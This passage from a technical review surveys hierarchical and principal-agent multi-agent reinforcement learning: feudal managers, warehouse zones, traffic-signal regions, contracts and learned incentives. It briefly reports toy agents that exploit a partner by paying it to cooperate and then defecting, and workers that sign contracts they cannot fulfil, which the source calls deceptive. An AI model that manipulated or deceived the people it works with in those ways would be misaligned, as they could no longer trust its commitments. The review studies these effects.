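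Workers that also received the task reward did better than HiMPo's workers on the easy version, but the runs varied so much that the difference could be due to chance. On the hard version, these workers did no better than workers that received only the task reward. Their results on the medium version varied widely, which suggests that they learned to deliver food in some runs but not in others.

The theorems don't explain this result. By the same cancelling argument, adding the task reward to the advantage gives a worker twice the total task reward minus a constant, so its best policy should stay the same. Workers that receive only the task reward are aligned with it by definition, yet they performed worst.

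The timing of the rewards is a better explanation. Under the combined reward, a worker that eats an item gets credit for it twice within the same goal, once directly and once through the advantage. It gets credit for a longer episode only once, through the manager's estimate of the future. The benefits of delivery arrive quickly enough on a small map that the double credit doesn't matter, but on a large map they arrive late, and the double credit for eating probably outweighs them.

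This would also explain why the advantage works so well. The manager looks further ahead than the workers, so its expected return rises as soon as a worker delivers food, and the worker is rewarded immediately for something that will benefit it only later. But since the manager judges each worker by that worker's own return, a worker gets no reward for the meals its delivery makes possible for the other nine. The result shows that the scheme can make workers more far-sighted and get them to act together, but it is much weaker evidence that the scheme makes them account for one another's interests.

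How long each goal lasted made little difference on average. Setting a new goal every two steps helped on the easier versions and hurt on the hard one, where finding and delivering food takes longer.

### Searching an area together

The second task tested exploration. Three, five or seven robots start at random places in an area with three rich spots, and visiting a square for the first time earns a reward that depends on how rich it is there. Marzi and colleagues divided the area into quarters and gave each quarter a sub-manager, so that a robot's supervisor changed when it crossed into another quarter. The sub-managers sent new goals every five steps and the top manager every ten. The table gives the average return over six runs:

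| Version | 3 robots | 5 robots | 7 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiMPo, with changing groups | 66 | 102 | 121 |
| Workers receive advantage plus task reward | 68 | 91 | 117 |
| Workers receive only the task reward | 73 | 103 | 117 |
| Sub-managers receive no task reward for individual workers | 33 | 52 | 67 |
| Groups fixed at the start of the episode | 51 | 80 | 82 |
| Two levels, one manager for all workers | 59 | 78 | 96 |

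Workers that received only the task reward ended up doing as well here as HiMPo's workers, and slightly better in teams of three. Robots earn the reward for a new square as soon as they reach it, so the workers had less need for a manager's estimate of future success. Marzi and colleagues report that HiMPo's workers needed less experience to learn.

Removing the individual worker's task reward from the sub-managers' reward, by contrast, cut the team's return by 45 to 50 percent. Without it, a sub-manager learns only from its manager's advantage. That signal is the same for every worker in the group, so it doesn't show which of the sub-manager's goals led to the good result.

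A third level helped only when the groups changed with the robots' positions. With fixed groups, three levels did no better than two, and with seven robots they averaged 82 against 96. A robot that had moved to the other side of the area still received goals from the sub-manager it had started with. HiMPo requires less from the designer than FMH, but someone still has to choose a suitable way to group the workers. Marzi and colleagues suggest that a system could learn the groups, which would take more computation and experience, but they did not test this.

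HiMPo was also tested on a harder StarCraft benchmark, with settings that were not tuned for the game. It beat the other methods that rely on messages between neighbours, but not IPPO or MAPPO, the two versions of PPO without a manager. All the units in these battles receive the same reward, so the manager gets the same result for every goal it sent at a given step and has to work out which ones helped. HiMPo's fine division of credit depends on the environment measuring each agent's contribution, as it did in the other two tasks, but many team tasks provide only one score.

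### Earlier and later versions of the idea

Li and colleagues introduced the scheme for one worker in 2019, training a simulated ant and a simulated swimmer to navigate mazes. A high-level policy chose one of several movement skills and kept to it for a number of steps. The low-level policy carried out the skill and was rewarded with the high-level advantage divided by that number. It could sense only the positions of its own joints, not the maze. In the swimmer's maze, the system succeeded almost every time after fewer than 200 rounds of training, while a method without a hierarchy almost never reached the goal in any maze. But Li and colleagues had to train the skills beforehand, because the manager can't sensibly estimate what results to expect until its worker can do something useful.

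Xu, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *HAVEN*, extended the scheme to teams in StarCraft and simulated football. Each agent has its own high-level and low-level policies, so no single manager directs the others. All the low-level policies receive the same reward, which is the task reward plus a share of the team's high-level advantage. The method did not need pretraining. Rewarding the low-level policies with the advantage alone reduced the win rate on one of two test maps to far below that of every other version.

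This is the opposite of what happened in the hard foraging task, where the task reward caused the harm. Xu and colleagues explain their result by the even division of the advantage. If three steps in a row earn the same reward, the agent can't tell which of them mattered, and the task reward provides that information. The agents in their games also share the task reward, so it does not favour one agent over the team, whereas in the foraging task it rewards an agent for eating food that it could have delivered. Designers may therefore do better to give workers the task reward only when pursuing it in the short term also serves the team's long-term interest.

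Hand-written rewards are still in use. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air-Ground Delivery in Urban System* (2026), a manager recommends sending an order by drone or by ground vehicle, and a worker picks the vehicle. The worker earns the shared task reward, plus a bonus for following the recommendation or minus a penalty for ignoring it. Designers can write this reward by hand because the manager's goals have an obvious meaning.

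Nobody seems to have published an independent test of HiMPo. Several other methods from 2026 also use the advantage to connect a team's success to its members' rewards, but they don't appear to build on it. *MAGIC* (2026) has no manager. It gives an agent a bonus for actions that affect what happens next, and the bonus shrinks when the team does worse than expected. *HiPER* (2026) applies the idea within a single language model that sets its own subgoals and then acts on them. It evaluates the last action under one subgoal using the return the model predicts when it chooses the next subgoal.

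Methods that train language models to divide work between them are closer to a manager with workers. *JHiMA-WebRL* (2026) has one module that breaks a web task into steps and another that carries them out. Both learn from the same task reward, but each is scored against a different average. The acting module attempts each plan several times, and the plan's success rate is compared with the average across plans. If attempts succeed three times out of four under one plan and once out of four under another, the first plan scores 0.25 and the second -0.25. Each attempt is compared only with other attempts at the same plan, so a success scores 0.75 under the poor plan and 0.25 under the good one. The acting module is therefore not penalized for a bad plan.

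*JHiMA-WebRL* also acknowledges that each module faces a non-stationary problem because both change at once, a difficulty that HiMPo's theorems do not cover. To cope, the method limits how far either policy can move in one update. HiMPo, which also uses PPO, has a similar limit. In both methods, the limit is no substitute for a proof that learning at both levels will converge.

*From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) trains a main agent that hands research questions to several subagents. It runs the whole team several times on the same question and compares each attempt with the others to calculate a team advantage, which the main agent receives. A separate judge assesses whether each subagent's work contributed, which determines how much of the team advantage that subagent receives. When the judge finds no clear effect, the subagent still learns from the team's result. The judge doesn't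 see the main agent's final answer or whether it was correct, so it can't give every subagent credit just because the team succeeded. Unlike in HiMPo, the environment doesn't measure individual contributions, so the subagents' rewards depend on the judge's ability to recognise useful work.

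## Managers that steer workers without setting their whole reward

In FMH and HiMPo, the manager sets its workers' rewards. In a warehouse, the operator already knows to reward workers for picking items, so the manager can leave those rewards unchanged and control where the workers go.

### A manager that hands out zones

*Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Logistics with Robotic and Human Co-Workers* (Krnjaic, Steleac and colleagues, 2022) adapted FMH to order picking, which means fetching the items customers have ordered. The team works for Dematic, a maker of warehouse systems, and tested the method in simulators. In one kind of warehouse, human pickers walk to the shelves and load items onto vehicles, and each vehicle visits several shelves before it delivers a complete order. In the other, picking robots lift storage boxes onto vehicles, which carry them to people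 at fixed stations. In both, a picker and a vehicle have to meet at the same shelf, and whichever arrives first has to wait.

The large warehouse with human pickers had 22 aisles, 1,276 item locations, 8 pickers and 16 vehicles. The designers split it into 22 zones of 58 locations each. Whenever a worker was free, the manager gave it a zone. The worker chose a location in that zone, and a standard route-finding program took it there. Because the worker couldn't choose a location outside its zone, the manager didn't need to reward it for obeying.

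The manager does not change how the workers are rewarded. A picker earns 0.1 for each item it loads onto a vehicle. A vehicle earns 0.1 for each item it receives and another 0.1 for delivering the order, and every worker loses 0.01 per time step. In the warehouses with picking robots, a picker earns 0.1 for each box it loads or unloads, a vehicle earns 1 for each delivery, and the penalty per time step is 0.001.

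The manager's reward is the sum of what its workers earn while carrying out its zone assignments. Suppose it sends a picker and a vehicle to their zones at the same time. The picker takes 6 steps to reach a shelf and load an item, so it earns 0.1 − 0.06 = 0.04. The vehicle takes 12 steps to receive an item, so it earns 0.1 − 0.12 = −0.02. The manager's reward for the two assignments is 0.02. This is the reverse of FMH, because the workers' rewards determine the manager's.

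The sum is a good substitute for what the operator cares about, which is order-lines per hour. (An order-line is one item and the quantity required.) A run in the large warehouse has 80 orders of about 5 lines each. However the workers divide the job, the 400 lines bring in 80 and the deliveries bring in 8. The 24 workers together lose 0.24 per step, so before discounting the total is

88 − 0.24 × (number of steps)

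The manager can raise this total only by getting the orders finished sooner. An individual picker's reward is less well aligned with that goal, because the picker gains 0.1 by claiming a vehicle that a colleague would have served just as quickly.

Krnjaic and colleagues compared three ways of training the workers, each with and without a manager. Workers had networks of their own, or shared one network with all workers of the same type, or had their own networks but also learned from each other's experience. The comparison also included rules that the industry uses. In one, vehicles follow a picker around the building. In another, pickers stay in their own areas and serve the vehicles that come. In the warehouses with picking robots, the rule gives each job to the closest vehicle. The table gives order-lines per hour over the last 50 training episodes:

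| Warehouse | Best industry rule | Own networks | + manager | Shared network | + manager | Shared experience | + manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human pickers, small | 901 | 1,053 | 1,026 | 991 | 1,031 | 1,020 | 1,028 |
| Human pickers, medium | 1,098 | 1,206 | 1,232 | 1,143 | 1,233 | 1,185 | 1,242 |
| Human pickers, large | 1,230 | 1,264 | 1,354 | 1,235 | 1,364 | 1,263 | 1,371 |
| Human pickers, two joined buildings | 677 | 733 | 794 | 689 | 797 | 740 | 804 |
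| Picking robots, small | 52.7 | 65.2 | 66.7 | 60.8 | 66.0 | 64.8 | 64.6 |
| Picking robots, large | 67.1 | 80.4 | 86.0 | 72.1 | 85.0 | 82.2 | 84.8 |

In the small warehouse with human pickers, which has only two aisles, the best team had no manager. Krnjaic and colleagues attribute this to the task being fairly easy. The manager became more useful as the building grew. For workers with their own networks, it added 2 percent in the medium warehouse, 7 percent in the large one and 8 percent in the two joined buildings. In the large warehouse, the best team without a manager beat the best industry rule by less than 3 percent, while the best team with one beat it by 11 percent.

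Workers that shared a network gained the most from a manager. Identical workers tend to make the same choices, and Krnjaic and colleagues attribute their poor results without a manager to the resulting collisions and deadlocks. Because of the same symmetry, two players did no better than a coin toss in the game where they had to choose differently. A manager can break the symmetry by sending workers to different zones. In the large warehouse with picking robots, adding a manager raised the pick rate by 18 percent for workers that shared a network and by 7 percent for workers with their own networks. These rates fit the explanation, although they don't measure deadlocks directly.

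Krnjaic and colleagues also credit the smaller number of choices per worker. But the drop from 1,276 locations to 58 overstates this benefit, because fixed rules already removed most of the pointless choices. A vehicle can go only to shelves that hold something in its order, usually about five, and a picker only to shelves where a vehicle is heading. The manager probably helped more by spreading the workers out.

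### Traffic lights with regional goals

Zones work less well when what happens in one depends heavily on the next, as it usually does in city traffic, where cars that leave one district arrive in another. Ma and Wu (2020), in *Feudal Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, introduced FMA2C, a system in which each worker controls the lights at one intersection. The designers divide the city into regions, and each region has a manager that sets a direction for traffic, such as north to south.

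A worker keeps a local reward, which falls as traffic builds up at its intersection, and receives a bonus for following the goal:

adjusted reward = local reward + C × match

The match is the cosine of the angle between the goal and the change in traffic that the worker observes, a measure that FeUdal Networks also used. It is 1 when the two point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The designer chooses the weight C. If C is 2, a worker that switches from directly opposing the goal to following it exactly gains 4, so on these two terms alone it should switch only if its local reward falls by less than 4.

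The worker also receives its manager's reward and a discounted share of the adjusted rewards of adjacent intersections in its region. This differs greatly from reward hiding, because a worker that carries out a bad order may lose reward both from its own longer queue and from its manager's poor result.

A worker that keeps a local reward can increase it without helping the overall goal. *Hierarchically and Cooperatively Learning Traffic Signal Control* (2021), which presents a different hierarchical method, warns that short-term targets such as queue length can diverge from the real objective, travel time. For example, an intersection can shorten its own queue by releasing cars into a street that is already full.

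No manager controls the whole city, so the managers have to cooperate too. Each one observes the traffic in neighbouring regions and the recent policies of those regions' managers, and its reward includes a discounted share of their rewards. Ma and Wu tested FMA2C on a simulated grid and on a model of Monaco. They report that it beat independent Q-learning, a simple greedy rule and the same method without managers on almost every measure.

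### A jam across the border

Suppose six intersections, A to F, lie west to east along one road. One manager has A, B and C, the other has D, E and F, and the worst jam is between C and D. In FMA2C, workers share observations and rewards only with neighbours in their own region, so the worker at C ignores the queue at D. The western manager can shorten its part of the jam by setting a goal of eastward flow, but this sends more cars to D, where the eastern manager may be favouring the cross streets. The managers exchange information and part of their rewards, but neither can set a goal for both C and D, where a single plan is most needed.

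Ma and Wu (2022), in *Feudal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Network Partition for Traffic Signal Control*, found that fixed regions became less effective when congestion spanned two of them, so they used regions that change with the traffic. They score each way of dividing the network by adding up, over all regions, the traffic that crosses a region's borders as a fraction of all the traffic at its intersections. Lower scores are better.

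Suppose the traffic between neighbours on the road is 4 for A and B, 1 for B and C, 10 for C and D, 1 for D and E, and 4 for E and F. Splitting the road in the middle, between C and D, scores 10/20 + 10/20 = 1. Splitting it between B and C scores 1/9 + 1/31, or about 0.14, and puts the whole jam under one manager.

The program starts with the whole network as one region and searches through ways of splitting it. As training goes on, it relies less on this score and more on a learned estimate of how well each division will work. For a network of 48 intersections, the search took 8.9 seconds, while trying every division took 42 seconds. Ma and Wu also tried a neural network that draws the regions directly, but it often grouped intersections that were not adjacent.

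All the managers in the 2022 system share one objective, the travel time across the whole network, and learn together with QMIX. Travel times in seconds were as follows:

| Network | Intersections | No managers | Fixed regions (FMA2C) | Changing regions | Best of four other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic grid | 16 | 421 | 265 | 229 | 251 |
| Jinan | 12 | 329 | 303 | 279 | 309 |
| Hangzhou | 16 | 341 | 335 | 318 | 336 |
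| Manhattan | 48 | 352 | 248 | 180 | 231 |

Fixed regions improved on the same method without managers by 37 percent on the grid but by only 2 percent in Hangzhou. On the grid they also lost to a rule that balances queues between neighbouring intersections, and in Manhattan they lost to two learning methods without a hierarchy. Changing regions gave the best result everywhere. A separate test on the grid compared only ways of drawing the regions. Fixed regions came last, and the search did almost as well as trying every division. This is good evidence that the borders caused much of the fixed regions' weaker performance.

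### What other groups found

FMA2C did less well in tests run by other researchers. In *Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks for Traffic Signal Control* (2021), Ault and Sharon built a common test called RESCO from established traffic models of two German cities, Cologne and Ingolstadt. They noted that the Monaco model in the 2020 paper had 18 extra traffic lights and inflated traffic that nobody had validated. They also thought there was limited evidence that the popular Manhattan model resembles the real city, which matters because the 2022 method had its largest lead on that model.

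On the German networks, methods previously claimed to be the best often did worse than independent deep Q-learning, in which each intersection learns alone with a neural network and no manager. FMA2C also needed about 1,400 training episodes, compared with about 100 for independent Q-learning. The comparison may favour independent Q-learning, though, because in the original designs it detects vehicles up to 200 metres away and FMA2C only up to 50. Ault had also helped design the version of Q-learning used in the comparison.

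A harder test is what happens when something goes wrong on the road. Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents*, simulated two random lane blockages per episode, with drivers who slow down, change lanes or look for another route. The table gives travel times in seconds, first in normal traffic and then with blockages, from each learning method's best stretch of training:

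| Network | Intersections | FMA2C | Independent Q-learning | Greedy rule | Fixed timetable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic grid | 16 | 216 / 234 | 146 / 192 | 145 / 161 | 205 / 214 |
| Cologne corridor | 3 | 88 / 127 | 92 / 150 | 135 / 158 | 76 / 117 |
| Cologne region | 8 | 98 / 109 | 86 / 102 | 85 / 93 | 115 / 129 |
| Ingolstadt region | 21 | 253 / 282 | 243 / 263 | 302 / 334 | 295 / 309 |

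FMA2C was not the fastest of these four methods on any of the networks, with or without blockages. (On a fifth network, the published table lists the greedy rule twice and leaves out independent Q-learning.)

Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless call FMA2C the most robust of the learning methods. Blockages slowed it by a smaller percentage than they slowed independent Q-learning on three of these four networks. But a percentage slowdown can look small when a method is already slow without blockages. On the grid, FMA2C was slower in normal traffic than independent Q-learning was with lanes blocked. The researchers' own measure, which compares whole learning curves with and without blockages, ranks FMA2C first on only two of the five networks.

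The methods were also trained in normal traffic and then tested with blockages, without further learning. In the Cologne region, FMA2C's travel time rose from 99 seconds in training to 292 with blockages, compared with 133 for the queue-balancing rule under the same conditions. Small changes in regional traffic seem to upset the match between the managers' goals and the workers' responses.

The results were better in the Ingolstadt region, the largest network. When FMA2C kept learning after the blockages began, it settled at about 303 seconds, compared with 334 for the greedy rule, while independent Q-learning failed to adapt. So managers may be worth adding in big, irregular networks, as they were in large warehouses, but this conclusion is based on one network.

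These tests may understate what FMA2C can do. Nguyen and colleagues took their FMA2C code from RESCO, so the two tests share any flaws in that version. They tuned independent Q-learning but kept FMA2C's default settings. They didn't include the method with changing regions, so the strongest traffic results for a feudal hierarchy still come only from that method's designers.

### Managers that only send signals

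FMA2C's managers still control part of their workers' reward. *TAG* (Paolo, Benechehab and colleagues, 2025) removes that part too. Its framework stacks any number of levels, and each agent treats the level below as its environment, sending actions down and receiving messages and rewards back. The agents at the bottom earn rewards from the task itself. In the experiments, every agent above them earned the sum of the rewards of the agents directly below it, much like the warehouse manager.

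Paolo and colleagues describe the upper levels as shaping what the lower levels observe. In practice, an upper agent only adds one input, such as a number from a short list, to a worker's own observations, and the worker uses both to choose an action. The upper agent doesn't hide or alter those observations, set a goal, change the reward or rule out any action.

The signals also mean nothing at first, so the agents have to learn a code, as the speaker and listener trained on a shared score do. Unlike that listener, a TAG worker has its own observations of the task, so it can do reasonably well before the signals mean anything.

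The experiments used teams of four workers on two tasks: a version of cooperative navigation, and a task in which the workers had to keep something balanced together. Some teams had a single manager, and others had a top manager above two sub-managers with two workers each. Paolo and colleagues averaged the results over five runs.

On the navigation task, only the teams with three levels matched a hand-written rule that assigns each worker a target and sends it there by the shortest path. MAPPO and IPPO, which have no hierarchy, eventually did about as well as the teams with two levels but took longer to train. On the balancing task, the best team had three levels, and its agents learned to compress the messages they sent up the hierarchy. Compression made results worse on the navigation task, perhaps because the agents learned to compress without regard to how well the team was doing.

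A third level may help partly because it gives each manager fewer combinations of signals to choose from. With five signals per worker, one PPO manager directing four workers has 5⁴ = 625 combinations, while a manager directing two has 25. This can't be the whole explanation, because teams whose upper levels used MAPPO, which doesn't have to choose among combinations, also needed three levels to match the rule.

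Paolo and colleagues checked whether workers used the top-level manager's signals by comparing them with each worker's actions. Each worker's actions lined up with the signals it received and not with those sent to other workers. The workers were therefore responding to the signals, but this doesn't show that the signals improved the team's performance. Replacing them with random numbers would have tested that.

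The paper also claims that the hierarchy helps maintain coordination as teams grow, but both tasks had four workers, so the experiments provide no evidence for this.

### What each method leaves to the worker

Suppose a vehicle can go to aisle 3 or aisle 9, and the manager chooses aisle 9. Under FMH, the vehicle can still go to aisle 3, but it gets less reward. Under the warehouse method, it can't go to aisle 3, but it still uses its own reward to pick a shelf in aisle 9. Under TAG, it goes to aisle 9 only if it has learned that following the manager's signal tends to raise its own reward.

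| Method | Manager controls | Worker decides | If the manager is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting rewards (FMH) | What the worker earns | How to reach the goal | A well-trained worker carries out the mistake |
| Adding a bonus (FMA2C) | Part of what the worker earns | Whether the goal is worth its cost | The worker may refuse if the cost is high |
| Restricting choices (warehouse) | Which options are open | Which of them to take | The worker has to do its best in the wrong place |
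| Informing (TAG) | One of the worker's inputs | Whether to use it | The worker can learn to ignore it |

How much freedom a worker should have depends on whether it or the manager knows more. Suppose that early in training the manager picks the better aisle half the time, while the vehicle alone would pick it 70 percent of the time. Restricting the vehicle to the manager's choice then lowers its accuracy by 20 percentage points, whereas a vehicle that is only informed of the choice can ignore it. If the manager later becomes right 90 percent of the time, a restricted vehicle benefits immediately, while an informed vehicle must first learn to follow the signal. It may learn this slowly if it ignored the signal early in training.

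Restricting a worker's choices also leaves its reward unchanged. Two vehicles in the same zone can still delay each other if their rewards favour it, and the manager can prevent this only by sending them to different zones. A manager that sets rewards could, in principle, reward a worker for giving way, if the designer had included that among the manager's messages.

The methods also differ after training, when rewards no longer influence the workers. An FMH worker then treats the message as one more input, as a TAG worker does, and goes to aisle 9 because it learned to do so. If an unfamiliar situation leads it to head for aisle 3 instead, no reward will correct it. But the zone still keeps the vehicle out of aisle 3, whatever the vehicle has learned.

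Nobody seems to have compared these methods on the same task. Krnjaic and colleagues built on FMH, and Paolo and colleagues call FMH the closest approach to their own, but neither group used it as a baseline.

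## Workers with preferences of their own

The warehouse workers' own rewards already served the operator, and FMH workers get almost all their reward from meeting their subgoals. Management is harder when workers have preferences that the manager did not choose, for instance because different companies own the workers.

In what economists call the principal-agent problem, a principal relies on an agent who has different interests and knows things the principal does not. Here the manager is the principal and the workers are the agents. Ahilan and Dayan say their manager has to solve this problem, but FMH leaves out much of what makes it hard. The designer wrote the workers' rewards, so there are no private preferences to discover. Rewarding workers for subgoals also doesn't reduce the manager's own reward, whereas an employer pays wages out of its profits. Ahilan and Dayan suggested that later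 work should study managers and workers whose aims conflict.

### Paying for results

In the standard model, the manager sees how the work turned out but not what the worker did. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) gives the example of a gold mine whose owner cannot see how hard a miner works. Under a fixed wage, the miner has no reason to work hard, so the owner does better by paying more when the miner finds gold.

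The size of the bonus matters a great deal, as some numbers from Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show. Effort costs the worker 0.8 and succeeds 90 percent of the time. Without effort, the work succeeds 10 percent of the time. Success is worth about 1.56 to the manager. If the manager pays a bonus b for success, the worker earns on average

with effort: 0.9b − 0.8

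without effort: 0.1b

Effort becomes worthwhile once b reaches 1. The manager then keeps 0.9 × 0.56, or about 0.5, compared with 0.16 if it pays nothing. If it could observe the effort, it could pay 0.8 for it directly and keep 0.6, so being unable to observe it lowers the manager's payoff by about 0.1.

With a bonus of 0.99, which is slightly too small, the worker stops trying and the manager's average falls to about 0.06. With a bonus of 1.01, the average falls by only about 0.01. A manager that isn't sure how large a bonus a worker needs should therefore offer a little extra, which Ivanov and colleagues call nudging.

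### Contracts that name a goal and a bonus

Shu and Tian (2018), in *M3RL*, trained a manager for workers whose skills and preferences it does not know. (The name stands for Mind-aware Multi-agent Management Reinforcement Learning.) The manager offers each worker a contract, which names a goal and a bonus for reaching it. The worker adds the bonus to whatever the goal is already worth to it:

worker's value for a goal = its own value + the bonus, if the contract names this goal

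It pursues the goal with the highest value and decides whether to sign. The manager earns something only when a worker reaches the goal in its contract:

manager's reward = sum over contracted goals reached of (the goal's value to the manager − the bonus)

In one of their tasks, workers collect four types of resource. A worker values its preferred type at 1 and the others at 0. The manager gains 3 for each item that a worker collects under contract, and can offer a bonus of 1 or 2. Suppose a worker prefers gold to iron:

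| Contract | Worker's value for gold | Worker's value for iron | Worker pursues | Manager keeps per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron, bonus 1 | 1 | 1 | Either | 2 if iron, 0 if gold |
| Iron, bonus 2 | 1 | 2 | Iron | 1 |
| Gold, bonus 1 | 2 | 0 | Gold | 2 |
| Gold, bonus 2 | 3 | 0 | Gold | 1 |

A bonus of 1 for iron only equals the worker's own preference, while a bonus of 2 persuades the worker and leaves the manager a profit of 1. A manager that always paid 2 would never have to learn what its workers prefer, but it would lose half its profit on every worker willing to work for 1.

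### Accepting goals they cannot meet

Suppose the same worker can dig only iron. If the manager offers it a contract for gold, it signs, walks to the gold and fails to dig it up, and doubling the bonus would not change that. The manager pays only for results, so it pays nothing, but it loses the worker's time.

Shu and Tian could have given the workers a rule that accounts for their skills. Under that rule, a worker that can't collect gold would value it at 0. Shu and Tian chose the simpler rule because they thought it more realistic, and they describe the resulting behaviour as deceptive. "Overconfident" may be a better word, because the worker gains nothing from a contract it can't fulfil.

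The manager has to tell unwilling workers from unable ones. For each combination of goal, bonus and length of time, it keeps an estimate of how likely each worker is to reach the goal within that time after signing. Each new result moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. If a worker delivers iron for a bonus of 2 but not for 1, the manager should offer the higher bonus. If a worker never delivers gold for either bonus, the manager should give it a different goal. The estimates change slowly, and ten failures in a row lower an estimate of 1 only to about 0.35.

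A second network, the mind tracker, follows each worker during the current episode. It learns by predicting the worker's next action from the worker's movements, contracts and record. If a worker has signed a contract for iron but keeps walking towards gold, the manager can change the offer before the episode ends. The manager then combines its information about all the workers and picks a goal and a bonus for each.

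To learn about a worker's skills, the manager sometimes gives it a random goal and keeps that goal for the whole episode. If the goal changed after a few steps, the manager would learn little about whether the worker could have reached it. FMH repeats its messages for a similar reason.

### How well the manager learned

Shu and Tian trained the manager on a population of 40 workers, drawing a few for each episode. In Resource Collection, four workers search a map with ten items. In the easiest version, each worker can dig at most three types of item, including its favourite. In the second, each worker can dig only one type, which may not be its favourite. In the third, each worker's favourite also changes at random every episode.

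In the harder Crafting task, eight workers collect raw materials, make parts and assemble finished items. The manager earns a reward of 10 for each finished item and nothing for the earlier stages, although it may have to pay workers to do them.

After training, the manager did about as well as one that was told every worker's true skills and preferences. Shu and Tian then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Two parts mattered most in Crafting, the mind tracker's training on workers' actions and a value estimate with separate forecasts for goals reached and bonuses paid. Without these, the manager got hardly any useful training signal. Another version, which identified workers by their behaviour in the last 20 episodes instead of by the record, learned very slowly in Resource Collection and not at all in Crafting. Recent behaviour is a poor guide because it depends on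 what the manager recently asked for.

In Crafting, the manager has to pay for materials long before it earns anything, so early in training it may learn to stop hiring. Shu and Tian avoided this by initially leaving the cost of bonuses out of the manager's training signal, which they compare to a loan. Pretraining in FMH guards against a similar problem.

They also tested teams in which new workers replaced 75 percent of the old ones every 2,000 episodes. The manager that kept its random goals for whole episodes adapted quickly. A version that experimented one step at a time never caught up, although the two had done equally well with a fixed population. Performance barely dropped when up to 20 percent of the workers' actions were random. With much more randomness, a Crafting team might never finish an item.

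A large limitation of these results is that nearly all the workers follow a script. They take the shortest path to the nearest item of their target type and never learn from their pay. In one additional experiment, Shu and Tian used workers trained by reinforcement learning, but each had been trained beforehand for a single goal. The manager learned more slowly with these workers but ended up doing about as well as with the scripted ones.

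A worker that learned could bargain for a higher bonus by refusing contracts. The worker that prefers gold gets 2 in total from a gold contract with a bonus of 1. If it refused one such contract and the manager responded by raising the bonus to 2, it would lose 2 once and gain 1 on every later item, so it would be ahead from the third of those items on. Scripted workers never try this, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether the manager could resist it.

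Shu and Tian also left out workers with mistaken beliefs about the world. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) studies this case for a single worker whose beliefs about the effects of its actions differ from the manager's.

### Paying agents that learn

A scripted worker responds to a bonus at once, but a learning worker responds only after training has made the rewarded action more likely, often many episodes later. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action only with rewards from the same episode, so a manager that treats giving a bonus as just another action may never learn that the bonus worked.

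*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) solved this by having each agent learn how the incentives (extra rewards) it gives other agents change their learning. The agents are equals, with no manager. After an episode, the agents that received incentives update their policies, and everyone plays again. Each giver then works out how slightly different incentives would have changed the recipients' updates, and through them its own reward in the new episode. It adjusts its incentives to increase that reward, minus a penalty for the amount it gave away.

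The Escape Room game shows why it helps to let agents reward each other. One of two agents has to pull a lever, which loses it 1 point, before the other can leave through a door and gain 10. The best possible total is 9, but pulling the lever only lowers an agent's own score. A reward of more than 1 from the other agent makes it worthwhile. Over 20 runs, pairs trained with the new method came close to 9, and teams of three, in which two had to pull the lever, came close to their maximum of 8. Ordinary learners ended up with negative totals. Ordinary learners with an extra action for giving rewards sometimes solved the game, but their results varied widely between runs.

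In a larger game called Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river. One agent became the cleaner, and the other picked nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Late in training, the picker also began to reward cleaning attempts that missed the waste. It probably forgot the difference between good and bad attempts because the cleaner no longer missed.

Yang and colleagues proved that two such agents learn to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma if they can calculate the effects of payments exactly. But when the researchers paired one with an ordinary learner, it paid its partner to cooperate and then defected. The pair's total reward was about −3, compared with −2 if both had cooperated. Such an agent learns to make payments that raise its own reward, so the payments help the team only if that reward depends on the team's success, as a feudal manager's does.

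The method requires the agent giving rewards to see or estimate the recipients' observations, actions and rewards, and to know that they learn by reinforcement. In the basic version, it also knows their policy parameters. A version that estimated these parameters still solved the Escape Room, but more slowly. Recipients can't refuse a reward, and Yang and colleagues warned that an agent might use this to exploit others.

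A manager can also succeed with a simpler method. *Managing multiple agents by automatically adjusting incentives* (Akatsuka, Teramoto and Courville, 2024) simulates three factories that buy parts from two suppliers. The cheap supplier charges 2 per part and can make 100 a day, while the expensive one charges 5 and can make 450. Half of each factory's reward is its own profit, and the other half depends on whether at least 80 percent of all the factories' orders arrive on time. Every factory prefers the cheap supplier, which then falls behind on its orders.

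The manager sees everything the factories see, plus their last orders, and pays them for each part at a rate that can differ between suppliers. Its reward is the factories' total earnings minus what it pays out. The manager and the factories all learned at the same time with DDPG, the method used in FMH. The factories' average score rose from 0.505 to 0.625, of which payments made up only about 0.008. Profits fell, but on-time delivery improved by more. Small payments were enough because they only had to shift some orders to the other supplier, and the factories shared the benefit of prompt delivery. Akatsuka and colleagues acknowledge that their factories were naive learners, and that cleverer ones might try to exploit the manager.

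### Contracts with a guarantee

Ivanov and colleagues looked for a proof that learning would converge to good contracts. In their model, the manager offers a contract at every step, the worker acts, and the manager pays according to the outcome. Their method alternates between finding the worker's best response to the current contracts and finding the manager's best contracts given that response.

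For a task with T steps, this procedure provably reaches a subgame-perfect equilibrium in at most T + 1 rounds. In such an equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing its plan at any point in the task, so the manager never depends on a threat that it would later prefer not to carry out. The proof works backwards from the final step, which becomes correct first because nothing follows it. It assumes one worker and exact solutions at every round. In trials on small random games with approximate learning, the manager came within 1 to 2 percent of the best possible result.

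With several workers, the guarantee needs an extra assumption, because the workers may settle on an equilibrium the manager did not intend. Ivanov and colleagues required contracts that make the recommended action best for each worker whatever the others do. FMH's message had a similar effect in the game where two players had to choose differently. Under these contracts, the manager pays according to everyone's actions, so it must be able to see them all.

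They tested it on the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent collect coins on a 7-by-7 grid. A coin is worth 1 to the agent of its own colour and 0.2 to the other, so every coin that the wrong agent takes wastes 0.8. The manager aimed to raise the agents' total reward at the lowest cost. It raised the total to the level of fully cooperative agents with payments of just over 30 percent of that total.

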